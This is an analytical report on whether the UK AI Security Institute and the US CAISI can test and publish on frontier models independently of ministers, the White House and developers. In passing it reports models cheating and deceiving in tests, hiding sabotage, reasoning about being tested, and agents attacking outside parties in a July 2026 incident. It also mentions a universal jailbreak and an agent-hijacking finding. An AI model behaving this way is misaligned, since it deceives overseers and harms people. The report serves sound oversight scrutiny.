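Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two private companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in some security work, but their detailed results are closer to CAISI's view than that suggests. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools. Semgrep tested whether models could find one type of flaw in code, which is a different skill from building an attack.

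#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% earlier that month, but the difference is small and doesn't affect the ranking.

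In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes said the results were preliminary and that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. But they didn't name those American models in their text, which makes the comparison harder to repeat.

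CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 has the most outside support. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September the center ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their warnings about the model deserve some suspicion. The security firm Irregular, which has a less obvious stake, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attacks at least once. That was the best result it had recorded from an open model, though still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

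A third government got a compatible result. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself concedes that GLM-5.3 trails the best American model. Baptista and Chen report that the company gave ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. A developer has no reason to invent such a gap, so CAISI almost certainly didn't make up the American lead in hacking.

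### What CAISI published after the halt

After the reported halt in June 2026, CAISI published three more model assessments, all about Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | CAISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026, with AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 |

CAISI (2026) completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, about a month after the reported order, so this wasn't a report finished before the order and published after it.

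NIST's list of the center's news shows no report on an American model in those months. The list isn't complete, since it leaves out the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, but journalists would probably have noticed an official report on a leading American model. The newest evaluation of an American model on the list is a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with UK AISI. UK AISI dates it to 18 December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

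AP reported on ABC News in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is therefore wrong if taken literally. Besides the three assessments, NIST's list includes newer documents on testing methods and on responding to incidents. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a narrower order to stop public reports on the capabilities of leading models. The simplest explanation is that the order, or the way officials applied it, stopped reports on American models but allowed reports on Chinese ones, though no official has confirmed this. AP may also have meant that no new assessment had appeared in the seven weeks before its story.

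The halt can't fully explain the imbalance, because CAISI had published no separate evaluation of an American model in the 17 months before it either. CAISI's instructions encourage the imbalance. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while NIST's task list includes assessing both American and "adversary" systems but doesn't require CAISI to publish anything on the American ones.

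The comparisons do give some information about American models. The GLM-5.2 report, though published after the halt, names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives their scores. But CAISI uses these models as a standard for the Chinese ones and doesn't explore the American models' faults in the same way.

This bias in what CAISI publishes can mislead people even if every number is accurate. Someone who reads all of CAISI's recent reports will learn of many weaknesses in Chinese models and few in American ones, whatever weaknesses each actually has. As in the earlier illustration, CAISI may publish nearly all its alarms about Chinese models, but it publishes almost none about American ones.

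The reports also don't show how fairly CAISI would treat misaligned behavior. They measure ability, cost, security and safeguards, but none of them tests whether a model cheats or deceives its user when nobody has attacked it. Irregular did find that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Anzen Research criticized the joint Kimi K3 assessment for not auditing the model's intentions. Chinese developers can't stop CAISI from testing for misaligned behavior, and the administration would have little reason to suppress the results.

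## How exposed is the UK institute to politics?

British ministers have about as much formal power over AISI as the Trump administration has over CAISI. No statute created the institute, so ministers can change its remit, replace its leaders or close it without passing a law. They have changed its remit and moved it from one department to another, but no minister is publicly known to have blocked or altered one of its findings.

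### A research body without a law of its own

AISI is legally part of the government. It has a chair and a vice-chair, but no board with the legal power to overrule a minister. Its staff are civil servants, who give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers under long-standing guidance called the Osmotherly rules. AISI appeared before MPs on 13 October 2026 on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

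In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised AISI more independence. He said a law would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run day to day. That law never came. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked about the government's plans for AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary". But on 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

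The government may still take some new powers. In October it proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That would give the state more power over developers, but it wouldn't protect AISI from ministers.

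AISI's place in the government has also become harder to describe since Burnham broke up DSIT. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that AISI now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit at the center of government, while the business department handles AI growth and investment. Narayan is the AI minister in both and attends cabinet. A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance directs the government's overall strategy. A week after the change, Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found it unclear how much of this Narayan would oversee day to day. Four months later, AISI's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

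The reorganization removed one conflict of interest, because AISI is no longer part of the department that seeks AI investment. But Narayan still works for both sides of that conflict, and the Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI. The move also brought AISI closer to the prime minister. Critics in Washington had a similar worry about closeness to the president when CAISI's senior staff reportedly began answering to the White House.

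### From safety to security

When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms AISI would test for. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the change.

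Misaligned behavior stayed in AISI's remit, and the institute has published much more about it since the change than before, including the sabotage tests, the cheating rates, the propensity study and the investigation of Mythos 5. In July 2025 AISI launched an international program to fund alignment research, with partners including Amazon, Anthropic and a Canadian government body. In a written statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan still listed strengthening "security and alignment" before release among AISI's purposes.

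AISI's published work is hard to reconcile with the idea that "security" was a euphemism for dropping misalignment. The emphasis on security helped the work on misalignment, since both the cheating rates and the July incident came from hacking tests. Published work is an imperfect measure of effort, though. AISI was growing anyway, and by 2026 models could work alone long enough to misbehave in more serious ways.

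How the institute's remit changed is more worrying than the change itself. Kyle dropped bias from its work with an announcement, and a later minister could drop misalignment the same way.

### Who runs AISI

In September 2025 AISI appointed Adam Beaumont as interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That background is useful to an institute that runs hacking tests and needs secret knowledge about weapons. But someone from an intelligence agency may be readier to keep a finding secret. Nothing in AISI's output suggests that this has happened, and AISI published its detailed reports on sabotage after he arrived.

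Jade Leung's position was a clearer conflict, because she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer treated this as a strength, because it helped AISI influence the rest of the government. A testing institute whose technology chief advises the prime minister is less likely to be sidelined, as CAISI was over Mythos. But her job as adviser also included promoting the industry whose models AISI tested. When she stepped down, Narayan praised her for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", which are areas where the government tries to attract AI investment by making it easier to build data centers.

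Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The conflict is now smaller, but she still helps lead AISI while advising the body that sets AI strategy.

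By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister. A Labour government still let him run the institute, which is a mild sign of independence from party politics. In Washington, by contrast, Collin Burns apparently lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic.

In Britain, having worked at an AI company has been no obstacle. Leung once worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI recruited to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people can design a good test for deception, and most of them have worked for a developer at some point, so a ban on hiring them would probably reduce AISI's competence more than it increased its independence. Staff who leave for the companies are a bigger concern. Developers pay far more than the civil service,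 and a tester who hopes to join one has a reason to test its models leniently.

### Deals with the companies it tests

The government signed agreements with three leading developers while AISI was testing their models. None is an ordinary purchase, and the advisory committee that reviewed Sunak's job at Anthropic described the company's agreement as non-binding.

| Company | Date | What the government hoped to gain | AISI's part |
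|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Better public services using its model Claude, data on AI's economic effects, help for startups | Joint research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible investment in data centers, AI in public services | More sharing of technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | An automated science laboratory, AI tools for research, education and public services | Joint safety research |

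The government announced the agreement with Anthropic and AISI's new name on the same day. Until July 2026 DSIT was responsible for both the agreements and the institute. An official there who read a draft with damaging findings about Claude would have known that colleagues were trying to put Claude into public services. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government's approach to AI had focused on growth, though the committee credited ministers with reducing some risks, especially to national security.

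Combining the two is reasonable in some ways. A government that plans to let a model answer citizens' questions needs to know whether its answers are deceptive, and the agreements gave AISI access that it had no legal right to demand. This defense is stronger for public services than for investment. If Claude misled people about their benefits, ministers would take the blame, so they would want an early warning. But if a harsh report led OpenAI to build its data center in another country, the public would hardly notice any harm the report had prevented.

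The published results don't suggest that AISI has been lenient. Its cheating study and its report on the July incident both named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements with the government. But these results can't rule out softer influence, such as a decision not to run a test.

#### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), a watchdog on jobs taken after leaving office. ACOBA's letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic once in office, at a roundtable with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set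 up.

ACOBA was more concerned about influence. It saw "a reasonable concern" that the appointment might appear to offer Anthropic unfair access to the government, especially while countries were debating how to regulate AI. It therefore set these conditions:

- He must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
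- For the same two years, he must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts with the government.
- His advice in that period must stay with strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits expired in July 2026. As an MP he remains under a separate ban on paid lobbying. The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025 and divided its work between other bodies.

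Sunak's appointment is weak evidence of bias at AISI. When ACOBA considered the case, he had been out of power for 14 months and had no authority over the institute. His example matters more for ministers who do have authority, because one who might later work for an AI company may prefer not to antagonise it. Ministers who oversee many other industries have the same incentive, but few of those industries have a state tester that a minister could quietly restrain.

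### Dependence on Washington

Britain relies on advanced AI that American companies build, and AISI relies on those companies' goodwill to test much of it before release. Reynolds argued against compulsory testing by saying that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. A developer could privately make the same argument against a harsh report.

The American government can apply pressure too. Three days before AISI changed its name, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. No document has shown that Britain chose the word "security" partly to please the United States, and British officials had their own reasons to stress national security, but the timing made it easy to suspect.

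In September 2025 the UK and US governments signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between AISI and CAISI. The US suspended it that December over trade disputes unrelated to testing. The institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following July, so their working relationship survived. The order that made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026 points to a more serious risk, because a similar order could cut off access to a model for AISI's testers along with everyone else in Britain.

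AISI's reports that summer are the best evidence that it does not simply follow the American position. They described misbehavior by American models in July, August and September, while CAISI was publishing assessments only of Chinese ones.

The institute's diplomatic role could make neutral testing harder. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants an agreement on AI safety, which he calls the Manchester Compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he needs the United States and China to support it. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. If an unflattering report on an American or Chinese model were due just before a summit, his officials would have a reason to ask for a delay.

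### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI systems that help build their successors. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published the warning the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had asked them to publish it that afternoon, when he was announcing his own plans for AI.

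*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes what the prime minister told MPs. He read out the view in the directors' letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", along with their caveat that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. The letter helped his case, but he didn't overstate the directors' confidence. He said his change of approach had come partly from AISI, as well as from talks with the companies and other leaders.

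If that is right, the institute influenced the prime minister at least as much as he influenced it. But he also decided when the public would see the letter, and he might not have released one that called the government's own use of AI unsafe the same day, or at all. The episode also shows that AISI's warnings may not lead to policy. Burnham announced, as one of his principles, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but six days later Reynolds rejected a law to require such tests.

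### AISI's record

AISI has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Sunak's Conservative government founded it, Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it and changed its name, and Burnham has called it "a global asset" and credited Sunak for it. An institute with support from both parties is less likely to lose its funding after an election, and its staff have less reason to shape their findings to suit whoever is in office.

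AISI also handled the July 2026 incident well. It published a report and notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, according to Eastern Eye. Narayan, the minister in charge, didn't hide the incident either. He told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" that summer's incidents, including AISI's. He added some excuses, such as faulty test set-ups and impossible tasks, but his statement was still unflattering to an institute he answers for.

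Parliament's main assessment of AISI, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is favorable. In it, the business committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called AISI's work "invaluable". It warned that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's system included the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, but did not include AISI's lack of independence from ministers. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

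The lack of known interference is better evidence of independence for AISI than for CAISI, because AISI has kept publishing bad news about models from its government's most important partners. The evidence is still limited. Outsiders rarely see drafts, and civil servants have a duty of confidentiality, so a minister's request to soften a paragraph or delay publication by a month could easily stay secret. Most of AISI's alarming findings, with the main exception of the July incident, have also suited Burnham, who wants other countries to take the risks of AI seriously.

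## What do agreements with developers give the institutes, and what do they keep secret?

AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers for most of what they can learn about a closed model beyond what any customer could. Both governments have announced the purpose of some of these agreements but published few of the terms. Outsiders mostly can't tell who sees a test result first or who can keep it from the public.

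### The known agreements

In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

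On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not say which terms had changed.

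The May announcement is the most detailed public description of CAISI's access. Developers "frequently" give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't cover confidentiality, CAISI's right to publish, or what happens if a developer withdraws.

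AISI's arrangements are voluntary too. It had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The British government has published at least one of its broader deals, the memorandum with Anthropic, which ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* cites from the government's website. The terms of each test, such as which version of a model AISI receives and for how long, are presumably in separate, private arrangements.

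| Agreement | Announced | Access described | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | No, only a description |
| Updated versions of those two | May 2026 | None | No |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Tests before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | No, only a description |
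| British government with Anthropic | February 2025 | Joint research with AISI | Yes |
| AISI's testing arrangements with developers | No single date | Tests before and after release | No known public text |

#### The deleted page

Six days after the May announcement, the Commerce Department's page about it was gone. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House answered her questions. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no public statement from the three companies either, and noted that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the end of the program.

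Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that summer that the center was still testing leading models as before. Government web pages can disappear for ordinary reasons, and this one's removal might have drawn little notice if officials hadn't reportedly told CAISI a month later to stop publishing its assessments. By September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), prominent groups on the left and right were asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models.

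### How the law keeps test results secret

A developer that hands over an unreleased model or the design of its filters will normally want a confidentiality clause, in which the tester promises not to disclose what it learns. But this promise doesn't override a government's duties under freedom-of-information law. If someone requests the information, officials need a legal exemption to withhold it.

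In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in an agreement with a developer therefore helps exempt the developer's information from release. The first exemption covers properly classified information, which may include the results of CAISI's classified tests.

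The fourth exemption fits CAISI's own results less well. If CAISI tests a model and finds that it lies about its work, CAISI produced that finding and didn't obtain it from the developer. A cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, can allow CAISI to withhold such findings. The law on these agreements bars the laboratory from disclosing the partner's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. The laboratory may withhold these results for up to five years, a period that covers several generations of AI models.

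NIST required members of its AI safety consortium to sign an agreement of this kind, but it hasn't said in its announcements whether the testing agreements with the five developers are of the same kind. If they are, the developers could argue that an unreleased model's rate of deception is commercially valuable information. The argument is much weaker after release, when any customer can try to measure the rate.

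Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because the institute is part of a government department. Several of the Act's exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest in releasing information before withholding it.

| Reason for secrecy | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets or commercial harm | Exemption 4, for information from outside the government | Section 43, with a public interest test |
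| Information given in confidence | Exemption 4 | Section 41, if disclosure would be a breach that someone could sue over |
| National security | Exemption 1, if properly classified | Section 24, with a public interest test |
| Intelligence agencies' information | Usually exemption 1 | Section 23, with no public interest test |
| Research results | Up to five years under a cooperative research agreement | Section 22A, for continuing research that the authority plans to publish, with a public interest test |

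Section 23 could matter for AISI's hacking tests, because the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Section 41 is less useful for keeping the agreements themselves secret. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair, a tribunal ruled that negotiated terms were not information one side had obtained from the other. Someone requesting the text of an AISI agreement could cite that ruling, although the government could still refuse on grounds of commercial harm or national security.

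Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 3 model before release. In January 2026 an MP asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible. The MP couldn't appeal to the Information Commissioner because this was a parliamentary question and not a freedom-of-information request.

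The government has not applied this policy consistently. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both disclosures made the institute look well connected, whereas a list of the models it had failed to get access to would have been less flattering but just as useful to the public.

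### What cooperation buys

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described some of the access they had given the institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the use of its own safety monitors. Anthropic let government researchers test its Claude models at several stages of development and study the filters that detect jailbreaks. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

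Testing under these agreements revealed flaws that the companies had missed or underestimated. OpenAI's work with CAISI uncovered two new vulnerabilities in the company's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but researchers then combined them with a hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. The government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Claude so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. A customer with an ordinary account might have found some of these flaws, but probably more slowly.

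These were security flaws, which developers have obvious reasons to want found. For studying misaligned behavior, access to the full chain of thought is more valuable, and AISI has had it for only some models. In the sabotage tests, it could read the Claude models' reasoning but not GPT-5's. In the cheating study, it had enough access to analyze the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Access evidently varies between models from the same company, even when they are already on sale.

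Unequal access can make the more open developer look worse. AISI could report Claude models' reasoning about being tested or hiding sabotage, but it could not see whether GPT-5's reasoning contained similar passages. Comparing the two companies by the number of worrying passages AISI has published therefore partly measures how much access each company gave, and a developer that notices this has a reason to share less.

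Testing with the safety filters off has a similar drawback. AISI's incident report described agents that misbehaved in July while some filters were disabled, and both developers could reply that the public never uses their models that way. A tester who wants to know how the product behaves should also run the test with the filters on, which requires no agreement once the model is public.

### The missing model

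On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved organizations. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

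That may be an overstatement. Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was already worried in 2024 by press reports that AISI couldn't get some models before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley Park. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

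Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, and that the Mythos version lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. AISI could therefore still study much of the model's behavior through Fable, like any other customer. But it lost the chance to report problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch, and to see how the less restricted version behaved.

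AISI also lost a chance to check an important claim. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behavior. AISI was unusually well placed to judge whether the new version was better, because it had watched Mythos 5 attack a real software project in July.

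#### Reactions

Some British officials saw the decision as part of a protectionist turn among American AI companies, but the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Reactions outside the government were sharper. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, predicted more refusals and called any British strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may come to see foreign testing as an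 attempt to govern American technology. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but no known statement from Anthropic or the White House supports that explanation.

#### Did Washington cause it?

American pressure was only a suspicion until 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who runs the office, had reportedly helped to stop CAISI's publications in June.

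An administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the same reason.

The request is well established, but its role in the decision about Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. At launch, Anthropic said that only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give others access, including foreign organizations.

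That explanation is incomplete, because AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organizations. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time it missed Mythos 5.1. The official's account would fit all three cases if American testers had already finished with Mythos 5 and Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, though this is a guess.

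AISI may have missed other models too. On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test these either, and described this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The evidence for that is weaker, because it comes from the report of a general request and neither company had confirmed it to Kelly.

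#### Access restored

The White House reversed its position within weeks. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that developers could again give models to AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, announced the next day that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

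AISI's relations with Anthropic seem to have survived. In a letter to MPs on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it. The more lasting problem for AISI is that an agreement with a willing developer may not be enough, because a request from the White House interrupted AISI's arrangements even though the White House isn't a party to them.

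### Does a tester who needs favors go easy?

A tester that needs a developer's permission for its next project has a reason to be gentle in its current report. It can do this without falsifying anything, by calling a lie a possible misunderstanding, leaving out the model's name, or choosing a test that is less likely to embarrass anyone. CAISI left out the names of the models that cheated in its tests, though no public evidence links that choice to its agreements.

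AISI published its cheating study on 21 July 2026 and its incident report on 4 August, both of which named Anthropic's models. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. These events could suggest that AISI puts honesty ahead of access, or that Anthropic punished it for being honest, but they may not be enough to establish either.

The timing doesn't establish either conclusion. AISI may not have expected to lose anything by publishing, since its access had survived earlier criticism. It would also have struggled to keep the July incident quiet, because agents had attacked people outside the institute. The White House's request is a simpler explanation than punishment. OpenAI's models had cheated more often than Anthropic's in AISI's study, yet OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also later accepted AISI's account of the incident, which a company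 seeking revenge would not be expected to do.

AISI's later reports are somewhat better evidence. AISI published its critical findings about Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico revealed the request and two weeks before the reversal, when it had strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. On 23 October, less than two weeks after regaining early access, it published the critical investigation of Mythos 5 by Järviniemi and colleagues.

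Fear of losing access evidently didn't stop AISI from publishing serious findings, but it might have affected the wording or the choice of what to study next. AISI's record of publishing major findings also doesn't rule out that it withheld minor ones. A tester would be most tempted to withhold those, because publishing them would do little good and might still annoy the developer.

Developers also have reasons to keep working with an institute that criticizes their models. AISI and CAISI give them skilled security testing, and Anthropic has said that governments bring expertise in areas such as intelligence analysis and threat modeling. A company that refuses access after a bad report invites suspicion that it is hiding other problems. These incentives are probably strongest for the largest developers, which want governments as customers and allies.

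The September request also changes the argument because, if the White House decides when AISI gets American models, flattering Anthropic or OpenAI won't secure the institute's access. AISI would have more reason to avoid annoying the White House, which might object to a report for reasons unrelated to the developer's interests.

### Can a developer veto a report?

A developer with a veto could stop a report, while one with only a right of review could read a draft and object, but the tester would still decide what to publish. Review can improve a report, because the developer may know that the tester used a faulty version of the model or that a sentence reveals a working jailbreak. It can also delay the report, and it gives the developer time to lobby against the conclusions.

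A right to remove confidential information falls between the two. It gives the developer little control if the tester decides what is confidential, but if the developer decides, it can remove the evidence and leave a conclusion that nobody can check. Anthropic removed material from a report by METR, the nonprofit tester, on Anthropic's research, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White refused to give the full text to the Commons business committee, and the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), then asked to see it in confidence.

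No publicly known clause gives a developer a veto over AISI or CAISI. NIST's two announcements don't mention a veto or a right of review, and neither does AISI's description of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that no such clause exists, since the institutes would be unlikely to disclose one in a press release.

The institutes' publications give a little more evidence about whether developers can veto reports. AISI published the cheating rates, the incident report and the investigation of Mythos 5. OpenAI and Anthropic might have let these through to avoid a scandal over censorship, but more likely they had no general veto. They could still have had a right to review drafts. CAISI's record is less informative because it has published so little about American models, and the order to stop publishing in June reportedly came from officials, not a company.

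The wording of a confidentiality clause could matter even after a model is released. A narrow clause would cover only what the developer supplied privately, such as an unfiltered version or the full chain of thought. The institute could then open an ordinary account, repeat the test on the public product and publish the result. A clause that covered everything the institute learned about the company's models could stop it from publishing even the results of that public test.

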